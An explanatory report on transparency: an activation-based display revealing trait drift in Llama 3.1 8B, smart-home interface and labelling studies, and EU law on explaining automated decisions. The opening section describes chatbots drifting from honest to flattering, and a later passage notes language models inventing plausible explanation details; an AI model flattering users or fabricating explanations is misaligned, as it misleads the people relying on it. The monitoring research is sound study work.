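A chatbot's behaviour can drift during a long conversation, for example from honest towards flattering, without an obvious change of tone. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, May 2026) reports a test of a display meant to reveal this drift. The display uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, rather than anything the model writes about itself.

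The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download and run, and measured six traits: empathy, toxicity, flattery, romantic tone, sophistication and how robotic the model was. For each trait, they calculated a score in four steps:

1. They instructed the model to show the trait, then to show its opposite, and recorded its activations both times.
2. They subtracted the average activations for the opposite from those for the trait. The result, *v*, is a direction that stands for the trait.
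3. During a chat, they took the activations *a* at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model replied, and calculated *s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖². A score of 0.5 means that *a* extends half the length of *v* in that direction.
4. They rescaled the scores so that people could compare one trait with another.

A circular chart showed all six scores, and a panel below it tracked one trait over the conversation. After each message, the interface highlighted the trait that had changed most.

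The 246 participants each had two ten-minute chats, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a chatbot that would play any character. Before each chat, they read the chatbot's instructions and predicted its traits on scales from −10 to +10. After each chat, they rated how it had behaved. Nobody saw a display in the first chat. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to see no display, 85 to see a fixed chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and 80 to see the live display.

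The main measure was the typical distance between a person's six ratings and the model's average scores over the conversation, with both on a scale from −1 to +1:

error = √[(1/6) × Σ(rating − score)²]

An error of 0.6 is equivalent to being six points off on every trait. When people predicted the starting scores in the first chat, their errors were 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing chatbot. After ten minutes of conversation, their errors against the average scores were 0.64 and 0.69, so talking to the chatbot had not made their predictions more accurate.

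In the second chat, people's errors were 0.36 standard deviations smaller with either display than without one, and 0.32 smaller with the live display than with the fixed chart. These effects are modest, and the benefit came mostly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more. The live display's advantage did not hold in secondary comparisons with the model's starting and final scores. Only people without a display became more confident that they could predict the model, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale.

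Karny and colleagues call their main result better calibration, but they compared people's ratings with the scores that the display had shown to two of the groups, not confidence with correctness. The researchers reply that people had to combine changing scores over a whole conversation and could not just copy one. That makes the task harder, but the display groups had still seen the scores used to judge their ratings.

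One participant, P224, for example, asked the chatbot for advice on making friends, found it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy. The model's empathy score was negative after every message, so the researchers counted this rating as a large mistake. The score may have reflected a coldness that wasn't apparent in the text, or the replies may have been kind and the score wrong. The researchers had checked that scores rose and fell with the amount of a trait specified in the instructions, but nobody independently rated the replies in these conversations.

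The study therefore shows that ordinary users can read an unfamiliar display of a model's internals and remember what it showed. It is still unknown whether they would be better at noticing harmful behaviour. A follow-up could ask them to predict the chatbot's next reply, or compare their ratings with those of independent judges who had read the conversation. The researchers recommend registering the hypotheses in advance and note that the scores apply only to this model.

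### A test for an interface

These experiments suggest a procedure that a window maker, or a council with a new refusal letter, could follow.

1. Recruit the people the interface is for. Engineers cannot stand in for tenants.
2. Use realistic events, including some in which nothing is wrong and at least one in which the interface gives a false explanation. For the windows, these could be a faulty sensor, a bedroom that really is hot because someone left a heater on, an ordinary warm afternoon, and a night when a resident opened the windows by hand but the app blames a sensor.
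3. Give a comparison group the ordinary disclosure, meaning the manual, the privacy policy and the raw log. If there is money for a third group, give it an empty explanation.
4. Ask open questions first, such as "What happened, and how can you tell?" The question "Was the bedroom sensor faulty?" gives away the answer. Two markers who don't know which interface a person used should score the replies.
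5. Ask how sure people are of each answer, then have them put the problem right in a simulated house.
6. Test them again later. A delayed test without the interface shows what people have learned. A live test, in which the app replays a fault some weeks after installation without moving the real windows, shows whether they can find the explanation when they are busy with something else.

The last step needs the participants' consent in advance. It also costs more than a questionnaire, which is probably why so few of these studies went beyond a single session.

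### What would count as failure

The designers should decide before the test what result would make them withdraw or change the interface. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 owners take part, half with the ordinary documents and half with a new screen, with these results.

| | Ordinary documents | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the explanation | 30% | 85% |
| Found the faulty sensor | 25% | 80% |
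| Recognised that the hot bedroom was really hot | 60% | 40% |
| Average for the two events | 42.5% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 45% | 90% |

The new screen has higher satisfaction and average scores. But its users are overconfident by 30 points, compared with 2.5 for the other group, and they have learned to blame the sensor whenever one room differs from the rest. In a real house, they might order a new sensor while a heater scorches the bedroom curtains. The screen should fail the test, even though it helps with the fault it was designed for. Adding each sensor's history might fix the problem, but the designers would then have to test the screen again with new events.

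An interface should also fail if people diagnose and fix problems no better than with the ordinary documents, if they accept its false explanations, or if they do well in the laboratory but cannot find the explanation at home. A small test cannot establish that an interface brings no improvement, because it can miss a real one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent, researchers need roughly 90 people in each group. If a company sets its standard only after seeing the results, it can usually find some measure, most likely satisfaction, on which its interface did well.

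## Smart homes and other connected devices

A refused claimant at least receives a letter that somebody can test and rewrite. The window owner had no document and learned that something was wrong when she felt the cold. Several features make connected devices harder to understand than a letter or a web page.

### Why connected devices are hard to understand

Many bulbs, locks and sensors have no screen, so people learn about them through an app on somebody's phone or not at all. The devices in one home may also come from several makers. Norval and Singh cite a survey in which the average American household had eleven connected devices. Most of the 55 possible pairs will never affect each other, but a householder may not know which ones do. In *Connecting the dots*, Woźniak, Walczak and colleagues observe that the hidden, scattered components of a smart home make it harder for people to troubleshoot.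 They ran three studies with realistic scenarios to learn how people picture the links between devices and diagnose problems.

When a device goes wrong, the effects can be physical and harder to ignore than a badly chosen post. Norval and Singh mention ovens that turned on during the night and smart locks that could get in people's way during a house fire.

Devices also collect data without their owners noticing. *The Little Book of the Internet of Things for the Home* (Gradinar, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2019) describes how many owners of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners were shocked to learn that newer versions mapped their homes in detail and sent the maps to the manufacturer. Even people who know what a device measures may not know what others can infer from the data. *OnLITE* (Railean and Reinhardt, 2020) cites research that used electricity meter readings to identify what was playing on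 a television.

One person usually sets up the devices in a home, but the devices also affect partners, children, lodgers, guests and cleaners, who may never have seen the settings or agreed to anything.

### A lock that people thought they understood

Simple rules can combine in surprising ways. Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, note that even experienced programmers struggle to write and reason about sets of "if this happens, do that" rules. They proposed giving each function of a device a priority instead. Their example was an imaginary front-door lock with four functions:

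- A resident can lock or unlock the door from a keypad. An unlock command lasts for one minute.
- When a resident's car arrives, the door unlocks for three minutes.
- When sensors behind the house detect a possible intruder, the door locks until they give the all-clear.
- The door locks automatically at night.

If two functions give conflicting commands, the lock follows the one with the higher priority. The keypad has the highest priority and the night lock has the lowest. If no function is giving a command, the lock stays as it is.

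Yarosh and Zave tested the lock on 20 employees of a large American company. Each read a 350-word manual and then said, for each of 20 scenarios, whether the door was locked, why they thought so, and whether they would want it locked. In one scenario, a resident drives home with a car full of shopping and is still carrying bags in five minutes later. Under the rules above, whether the door is locked depends on the time of day.

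| Time since the car arrived | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The door unlocks | The door unlocks |
| 3 minutes | The command ends, and no other function takes over, so the door stays unlocked | The command ends, and the night lock takes over, so the door locks |
| 5 minutes | Unlocked | Locked |

In *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*, Yarosh reports that most participants misjudged the shopping scenario and that nobody answered every question correctly. She thinks people expect an automatic lock to err on the side of locking. The 87% in her title is not a whole number of people out of 20, so it may come from a slightly different count.

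Norval and Singh cite the study as evidence that people misunderstood how the lock worked, even though they claimed to understand it. Zave and colleagues found the results more encouraging, because 88 per cent of all answers were right, and guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Both descriptions are fair, since a good average can include a few scenarios that nearly everyone gets wrong. But 88 per cent is low for a front door, because someone who thought about the lock five times a day would make about four mistakes a week at that rate, though everyday situations may be easier than the ones in the study.

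The lock almost always behaved as most participants wanted. The only exception Zave and colleagues report was the intruder function going off during a party. So people would probably have been happy for the door to stay unlocked while they carried in the shopping, but they did not expect it to. A device can therefore do what its users want and still leave them mistaken about whether their home is secure.

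Participants easily understood that an unlock command lasts for a minute, but they found it hard to know what happens afterward, because the lock might return to its previous state, go to a default or stay unlocked. A display by the door could remove the doubt by showing "Unlocked until someone locks it or night begins at 10 p.m."

The participants had just read the manual and were thinking about nothing else, so they may have done better than tired residents would. But residents can try the handle, and they might learn within a week how the lock behaves.

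### What people want to know about their homes

The open windows were one of four scenarios in Norval and Singh's first study. They surveyed 126 people through Mechanical Turk, showing most of them two scenarios each. After reading what had happened, respondents wrote what they would most want to know. The table gives some of the most common themes in their answers. An answer could fit more than one theme.

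| Scenario | Answers | What people wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| A voice assistant may be recording all the time | 67 | What it sent over the network (52%), what it recorded (39%), how to prevent this (25%) |
| Smart windows open on a cold night | 74 | Why they opened (49%), which data source triggered them (49%) |
| A fridge's maker plans to use shopping data for advertising | 69 | What the fridge sent (54%), how others use the data (45%), who has access (35%), how to prevent this (33%) |
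| A front door fails to lock after dark | 62 | Which data source prevented it (45%), how to stop it happening again (44%), why it did not lock (35%) |

People mostly asked about causes when a device did something physical. When they were worried about data, they asked where it went and what others did with it. A smart home therefore needs both an event log for questions about causes and a record of data transfers for questions about data.

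The researchers then revealed the cause of each problem. The door, for example, stayed unlocked because a sensor could still detect the resident's phone several rooms away. Respondents suggested how the system should present this information. Many wanted an automatic alert when something unusual happened, such as one sensor disagreeing with the others. For the window problem, many suggested graphs of the temperature readings. But they made these suggestions after learning that a sensor was probably faulty. An owner who has just woken up in the cold doesn't know that and might not think to look at a graph.

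In the two privacy scenarios, respondents commonly said the information would lead them to use the device less or stop using it. More than 80 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about how smart devices operate, and a similar share wanted to find out more. However, 45 per cent rated their technical knowledge as advanced or expert, and none were 60 or older.

### Designing a control panel

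For the second study, Norval and Singh held two workshops, each lasting two hours. Five people from the survey attended one, and six computer science students attended the other. They first wrote 55 requirements for a transparent smart home and sorted them into things it must, should or could do. Afterwards, the researchers grouped the requirements into nine categories, five of which concerned transparency:

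- **Oversee:** see what the home is doing in general.
- **Explore:** look around out of curiosity.
- **Investigate:** find out what lay behind a particular event.
- **Notify:** receive an alert about unusual behaviour.
- **Usability:** get the information in a form that people can use.

The other four categories were control, safety, security and engagement.

Each group then designed screens for a tablet or wall panel that a resident could use to investigate two mysteries. In the first, a smart bulb changed colour and flashed for no apparent reason. In the second, gardening adverts appeared on a smart TV soon after someone installed a doorbell camera overlooking the front garden. As the groups designed each screen, a researcher told them what it would reveal. The bulb was receiving commands from overseas. The adverts resulted from gardening programmes watched on the TV and from online purchases,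 not from the doorbell.

The two groups' designs had seven elements in common, although neither group ever saw the other's screens. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to the cold night.

| Design element | What the window owner could find out |
|---|---|
| Status indicator | Whether the system has detected a problem |
| List of devices | Where to find the page for each sensor |
| List of rooms | Which devices are in the bedroom |
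| System logs | What happened before the windows opened |
| Connection records | Which devices and services exchange the readings |
| Privacy settings | What she can change about the use of her data |
| List of advertising inferences | What companies have guessed about her |

Participants had mostly argued for something friendlier than a log, but both groups made logs prominent when they had a fault to investigate. The students wrote their log entries more like explanations, while the other group laid theirs out more like a table. The overlap between the groups is encouraging, but the same researcher led both workshops and set the same problems. One of those problems was about unexplained adverts, which made a page about adverts an obvious addition.

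### Testing the panel

For their third study, Norval and Singh merged the two designs into one set of screens and recruited 56 new people through Mechanical Turk. Participants saw pictures of the screens in order, with a description of each step, and then explained in their own words what had happened.

| | Flashing bulb | Gardening adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 66% | 91% |
| Extremely confident | 30% | 41% |
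| Somewhat confident | 59% | 55% |
| Not at all confident | 11% | 4% |

Most people who misdiagnosed the problem with the bulb blamed a technical fault or something similarly general. In a real home, that mistake could lead someone to replace the bulb instead of changing her passwords. The screens showed that commands were coming from overseas, but people had to work out that this suggested an intruder. A line such as "Someone outside your home may be controlling this bulb" would have spared them that step.

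Confidence was only loosely related to accuracy. The share of correct answers was 25 percentage points higher for the adverts than for the bulb, but the share of people who were extremely confident was only 11 points higher. Norval and Singh do not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, but their totals give a minimum for how many people were confident but wrong. For the bulb, 50 of the 56 people were at least somewhat confident and only 37 were right, so at least 13 were wrong but had some confidence, a possible sign of poor calibration.

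The panel scored 72.1 out of 100 on the standard usability questionnaire, just above the 71.4 that earlier research associates with a "good" system. Participants also divided 100 points among the five transparency categories according to importance. "Notify" received the most on average (24.1) and "explore" the least (15.1), but the differences were not statistically significant. All the further requirements that participants suggested fitted one of the nine existing categories, but categories as broad as "control" and "usability" would accommodate most suggestions.

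The study shows that most people could interpret the screens, but it didn't test whether they could find them, because nobody operated a working panel and the pictures led everyone straight to the relevant page. In a real home, a resident might open the wrong menu or give up. The study had no comparison group with an ordinary app or a raw log, so it is unclear how much the design helped. The adverts question may also have been easier, because it asked whether one particular device was involved. As in the survey, nearly all participants already owned smart devices, and few were over 50. Norval and Singh call their findings indicative and suggest testing the designs with real devices and users.

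### Labels on the box

Unlike a control panel, which helps after installation, a label can help people decide whether to buy a device. Railean and Reinhardt had already designed a printed privacy label that lists the data a device collects, how often it sends them, who receives them and why, and how long the recipients keep them. The label for a fictional temperature and humidity meter shows that nine partner companies can see its data and that one purpose is targeted advertising.

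People who tested the printed label wanted more detail than it had room for, so Railean and Reinhardt built an online version, OnLITE, which shoppers open with a short code on the label. Shoppers can use it to compare devices side by side and see samples of the data. The samples can reveal differences that a written description hides. For example, two devices may both collect a "customer number", but one maker might use the customer's email address and the other a meaningless code.

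OnLITE also draws each data flow as a line whose width depends on the size of each transfer multiplied by its frequency. The width can be misleading because it doesn't show how sensitive the data is. Suppose a meter sends one kilobyte of humidity readings every minute and one kilobyte containing its internet address once a day. The humidity line would be 1,440 times as wide, even though an advertiser could use the address to trace the owner's location. One view therefore colours the lines by sensitivity.

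Fifteen people from a German language study group in Kiel tested OnLITE while thinking aloud, and the researchers revised it after each group of five. Participants found it straightforward and useful, and it led them to question some of the manufacturers' claims. Their skepticism is good because the manufacturers would supply the information themselves, and a clear label could still present false information.

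The official American label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, is a voluntary security scheme from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Qualifying products would carry a code linking to details such as how long the manufacturer promises security support and how to set up the device safely. In October 2026, the commissioner in charge hoped that labelled products would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

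The FCC is still settling the basic rules for its Cyber Trust Mark, a label for connected devices. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency is consulting on the label's design and placement, on complaints and on products that break the rules. Manufacturers would have to renew each certification every three years, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The FCC may also require more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children. It is accepting comments until 23 December 2026.

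Printed labels can go out of date, and renewal would solve this only for people who follow the link. If a manufacturer certified a camera in January 2028 and never renewed, a box still on the shelf in February 2031 would carry an expired mark. The label also covers only security, so automatic windows with excellent security and a current certificate could still open on a cold night because of a faulty sensor.

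### Asking the house

People who cannot find the right screen might prefer to ask a question aloud. In 2019, Norval and Singh explored using voice assistants to query a home's logs and provenance records, and some of their survey respondents suggested this for the voice assistant scenario. Speech suits devices without screens and helps people whose hands are full. But it makes comparing three columns of temperatures difficult, and everyone in the room hears the answer. When the voice assistant is itself the device under suspicion, its manufacturer controls the answers, so a resident who wants to know whether it is recording her needs an independent source, such as her internet router's record of what the assistant sends.

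Language models could make such conversations more flexible. Some smart-home software infers from sensors what a resident is doing, such as cooking. To explain an inference, existing systems pick out the sensor events that mattered most and turn them into sentences with fixed rules, so the explanations are stiff. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) evaluates two alternatives. In one, a language model both identifies the activity and explains its conclusion. In the other, a different model identifies the activity and the language model only writes the explanation.

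The second arrangement is easier to check. Suppose the sensors record movement in the kitchen at 07:02, the fridge door at 07:03 and the stove at 07:05. The language model might write that the resident is making breakfast because she opened the fridge and turned on the stove. Both reasons match entries in the log, but if the model adds that she is frying eggs, no entry supports it. Invented details like this are dangerous because they usually sound right, since the model has learned a lot about how people live. When the same model also identifies the activity, its explanation has the weaknesses of any model's account of its own reasoning.

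A language model also has to detect when something is wrong. *SmartBench* (2026) evaluates language models in simulated homes where devices are in abnormal states, a problem similar to the bedroom sensor's. This kind of benchmark can show whether a model detects a fault, but researchers still have to test whether residents understand the model's explanation.

### People who did not install the devices

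All the scenarios in Norval and Singh's studies take the point of view of the person who owns or runs the devices, and leave out other people the devices may record. The doorbell camera's owner wanted to know whether it had affected her adverts, but it may also have filmed the postman and the neighbours' children, who have no app or account. Visitors often assume that a device collects data about them only if they use it or register with it, so they may not think to ask.

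Guests in a smart home won't have the app, so an interface for them has to be in the building. A camera could have a light that comes on whenever it records and a cover that anyone can close. A card in the hall could list the rooms with cameras or microphones. But a guest who reads the card on arrival would have to object in front of her host, so it would be kinder to mention a bedroom microphone in the invitation.

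A household can share a wall panel more easily than an app on one person's phone, but like any log of the home, the panel can expose people's movements to each other. It could show everyone what each device can record while keeping each person's entries private. But some events involve two people, such as a conversation that a microphone picks up, and no setting will satisfy both if one wants to keep the recording and the other wants it deleted.

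Guests also need simple instructions. Yarosh and Zave asked their participants how they would explain the lock to someone staying for a week. The most common answer was to tell the guest that the keypad always works. It does, because it has the highest priority, and a guest who knows this can manage without understanding the other three functions. Designers could give every device that moves or locks something one manual control that always works.

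### Sensors in public places

Sensors on a street can be harder to avoid than those in a friend's house, because people may have to walk past them to get to work. Jacobs, Loveday and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prototyping an IoT transparency toolkit to support communication, governance and policy* that people may have no practical way to opt out except by avoiding the place. City officials may treat sensors for parking or air quality as routine equipment that needs little public discussion.

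Jacobs and colleagues designed a toolkit of questions for organisations to answer about their sensors, ideally before installing them. They drew 93 questions from regulations, technical standards and industry guidelines, and added others from a workshop with nine local people and interviews with those running projects in Bristol and Aberdeen. The questions include what data the sensors collect, whether the project has a planned end, and whether there is an explanation in plain English. The toolkit selects questions according to the organisation's type and the project's stage.

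An early version of the toolkit had about 80 questions on cards. A citizens' group that monitors air pollution in Aberdeen discussed them for about two hours and thought this would help it write an FAQ page for its website. The group was a friendly audience with little to hide. A company that wants to track shoppers could skip an awkward question, since the toolkit does not oblige anyone to answer or publish anything.

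Asking early means the answers can still change the design. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of Chicago's Array of Things, a network of urban sensors that was not transparent at first. After the public objected, the project revised its privacy policies. It also changed its equipment to process more data inside each device, so that it transmitted less sensitive information.

Passers-by need something shorter than 80 cards. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second who can read a sign from seven metres away has five seconds, enough for about 20 words. A sign could read "Air quality sensor. No camera or microphone. City council, until March 2028", followed by a web address for the full answers. Most people will never visit the page, but a journalist or a residents' group might, and anyone who reads the sign will at least know that there is a sensor to ask about.

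### Design criteria for connected devices

These criteria combine the findings above with some judgement about what they imply. No study has tested the full set together.

| Criterion | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Show the current state and what will change it next | People misjudged what the lock would do when a command ended | "Unlocked until 10 p.m." |
| Keep one history for devices from all makers | People asked which data source had caused an event | The window's entry links to the bedroom sensor |
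| Show where data goes as well as what devices do | People worried about privacy asked what devices sent and who used it | A list of companies that receive the fridge's data |
| State the likely cause and how to check it | A third of people did not identify the hijacked bulb | "The sensor may be faulty. Is the bedroom hot?" |
| Provide a manual control that always works | Guests can rely on it without learning the other rules | The keypad by the door |
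| Inform people who have no app or account | They cannot see the settings | A light on the camera, a card in the hall |
| Keep information up to date after purchase | Software, data partners and security support change | A label code that leads to the current details |
| Test with working devices and a comparison group | Pictures do not show whether people can find a screen | A replayed fault some weeks after installation |

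Some of the criteria conflict. A single history makes faults easier to trace, but it gathers records of everyone's movements in one place. The history could hold only device events by default and add the identity of a phone or person when a resident is investigating a fault.

Alerts are the hardest part to get right because people want to hear about problems but soon tire of false alarms. If each of eleven devices sent one unnecessary alert a month, the household would get 132 a year, or more than two a week. The way an alert is delivered could depend on how soon someone has to act. A possible fire justifies waking the owner. If a door fails to lock, the owner needs a message the same evening, with the reason and a button to lock it. A notice that the fridge has a new advertising partner can wait until morning, as long as it arrives before the fridge sends that company any data.

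## What European law means by meaningful information

Design criteria are voluntary, but European law requires some kinds of transparency. When an organisation makes an important decision about someone entirely by automated means, the GDPR gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation does not define "meaningful", but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what the phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

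### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by a credit-scoring firm, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her financially unreliable. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic behind her score. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more, but lost in October 2019.

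The firm had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good. This information was easy to read, but it contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

CK asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, to make the firm comply. The city refused because it thought the firm had already told her enough, although the firm had added nothing since the ruling. She challenged the refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which then had to decide exactly what the firm owed her. The court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least:

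- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the firm had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted her to be able to check this information against other people's scores, calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his advisory opinion as the Court's Advocate General, Richard de la Tour (2024) describes this list as covering at least 25 comparable people, without hiding their identities. The Vienna court believed that CK needed all of this information to verify the firm's account, and asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required its disclosure.

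CK's claim was against the scoring firm, although the phone company had refused her. Richard de la Tour cites an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the Court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, both companies could deny responsibility, the lender because it had not calculated the score and the agency because it had not refused anybody.

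### Useful and intelligible at once

The Court began by comparing the regulation's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" stress that the information is useful, the Romanian word stresses that it is relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words stress that it is important. The English "meaningful" and the German *aussagekräftig* can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. On this reading, the information given to CK had to be both useful to her and something she could understand.

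The Court read "logic involved" in the same way. The Czech version refers to a procedure and the Polish one to principles, so the Court required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The word "actually" matters in CK's case because the firm's account did not match the result.

The GDPR lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. According to the Court, the main purpose of the explanation is to let them use these rights effectively, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons. The article on automated decisions does not mention an explanation; the word appears in the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights. The Court nevertheless held that the right to meaningful information includes a genuine right to an explanation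 of both the mechanism and the result.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company therefore cannot just send CK the expert's formula and leave her to work it out. But a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The company must make clear, in plain language, which of the person's data it used.

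For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough for the firm to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it is much simpler than the expert's list. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be sufficient, and did not specify how many such changes a company should describe or who should choose them.

### A score of 54

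An invented score shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a firm adds up four values, and applicants need 60 points to pass.

| Factor | Applicant's value | Value in the next band up | Total if only this factor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 23 | 57 |
| Age | 14 | 16 | 56 |
| Time at current address | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Area where she lives | 8 | 15 | 61 |
| **Total** | **54** | | |

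The firm writes to the applicant: "Your score was 54 and you needed 60. If your address had been in the next band, your score would have been 61." This explanation is short and easy to understand. It also gives her grounds for a challenge, since she can argue that her neighbours' finances have little to do with whether she will pay a €10 bill.

However, the firm chose which change to mention, and she cannot tell from the letter that a longer stay at her address would also have been enough. That might be more useful to know, as she may reach the next band in a few months without doing anything.

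She cannot check the address value either. She learns from the letter only that the next band is worth seven points more. The firm could have given her address 1 point instead of 8, and the next band 8, and the sentence would be the same. Her other three values would then add up to 53 instead of 46. She also doesn't know where the bands begin and end, so the firm could have put her in the wrong one without her knowing.

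Worst of all, the letter would look identical if the firm had used a different rule. CK's experience shows that this is a realistic concern. With all four values and the formula, an applicant could at least confirm that they add up to 54, but a dishonest or careless firm could produce many formulas that give 54 for one person. The expert's list would have helped, because it would be much harder to invent a formula that also gave the right scores for 25 others. If a neighbour in the same band had received 15 points for her address, the applicant would know that something was wrong.

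The Court dealt with part of this problem. Under the general right of access, CK can check her personal data and obtain the profile that the phone company received. If that profile differs from the favourable score she was sent, the firm must explain how it produced the profile. But the Court did not adopt the comparison list, and the counterfactual it suggested would not let CK test the firm's explanation herself. A false explanation breaks the law, but she may need someone with access to the firm's records to prove it is false.

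With only four factors, the firm could do better by sending the customer the whole table. That would hardly be too complex, and it would keep the firm from picking the most convenient reason. A firm could not produce such a table for a model with thousands of features, so it would have to select the main factors, and someone else would have to check the selection.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

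EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value for that reason, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Richard de la Tour reports that Austria's supreme court treats scoring algorithms as trade secrets. Austrian law also generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a company's trade secrets. Together, these positions would have let a scoring firm refuse most requests like CK's.

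The Court held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance like this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure covers other people's personal data, including the comparison scores. The decision should not leave the applicant with no information.

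In the invented example, an authority might look at all four factors and let the applicant see how the address bands work, while keeping the other values secret from competitors. It could also recalculate her score to check that the formula gives 54.

The Vienna court noted that if only an authority or a judge saw the material, the applicant would lose the detail she needed to verify the explanation and challenge the decision herself. This is a real loss, but an authority with the firm's records and the power to demand more can check whether an explanation is true better than she can with a printed formula.

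A bigger weakness is that the procedure starts when a company claims secrecy. A firm that sends a plausible but false sentence and claims no secret may never have to show its records unless the applicant becomes suspicious and complains. A complaint can also take a long time. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the Court of Justice's ruling. The case then went back to Vienna because the Court interprets EU law but does not settle the dispute.

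### Duties to provide and duties to explain

Other EU laws also require transparency, but they differ on whether information only has to be available or the recipient must also be able to understand and use it.

| Duty | What people receive | What the law asks for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Decision subjects get an explanation of a fully automated decision | Understanding, so that they can contest it | In force |
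| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system get instructions and an interpretable output | Understanding, but by the organisation | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People learn that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | Availability of one fact | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision subjects get an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision | Understanding | Formally in force, but probably of little use yet |
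| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Users get reasons when a platform removes or restricts their content | Understanding, so that they can seek redress | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users can read the main criteria behind recommendations | Mostly availability, in plain language | In force |
| Data Act, Article 4 | Owners and renters of connected devices get the data their devices generate | Availability | In force |

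Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to give a specific statement of the facts, the rule or law behind a decision, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Under this rule, Facebook would have had to tell much more to the Australian whom it told only about "malicious or misleading content". Article 27, by contrast, requires platforms to put the main criteria for their recommendations in their terms and conditions. The NameDrop experiments showed that almost nobody reads those, so a platform can comply in full without informing many of its users.

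The duties in Article 50 of the AI Act are narrow but easy to understand. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, by the law firm Reed Smith, lists the situations they cover, including AI-generated content, deepfakes and systems that try to recognise emotions. A label that reads "This video was made with AI" is enough for viewers who only want to know whether the events happened, but a similar label would not tell a loan applicant why an AI system had refused her.

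The Data Act could help the owner of the smart windows get her log, including the readings from the cold night. It entitles her to readily available data from the device, free of charge, along with whatever she needs to interpret them, such as the units. But the manufacturer does not have to tell her which sensor caused the windows to open, so she would still have to search the log herself or pay someone to do it. She can also ask for her data to be sent directly to a repair company, which could find them very useful.

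She probably could not rely on the AI Act instead. The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which probably excludes both her window controller, which just averages three numbers, and the council's calendar-month rule. Even a more sophisticated controller might fall outside the rules for high-risk systems. Under an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only comfort or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The GDPR's right to an explanation has no such gap, because it depends on the decision's effects and not on how sophisticated the software is.

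### Postponements and open cases

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortly before its main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postpones these rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm COBALT cites credit assessment and recruitment as examples of the sensitive uses, and medical devices and lifts as examples of the regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the rules mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but the other institutions insisted on fixed dates.

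The new rules will not cover a high-risk system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A lender could keep using a scoring system from early 2027 for years, as long as nobody significantly redesigned it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The postponement applies to Article 13 but not expressly to Article 86, the AI Act's own right to an explanation. This right could add to the GDPR's protection because it also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system falls under the right until then. That seems the more likely reading, though a court could disagree.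 For now, someone refused credit by an automated system has a much stronger case under the GDPR.

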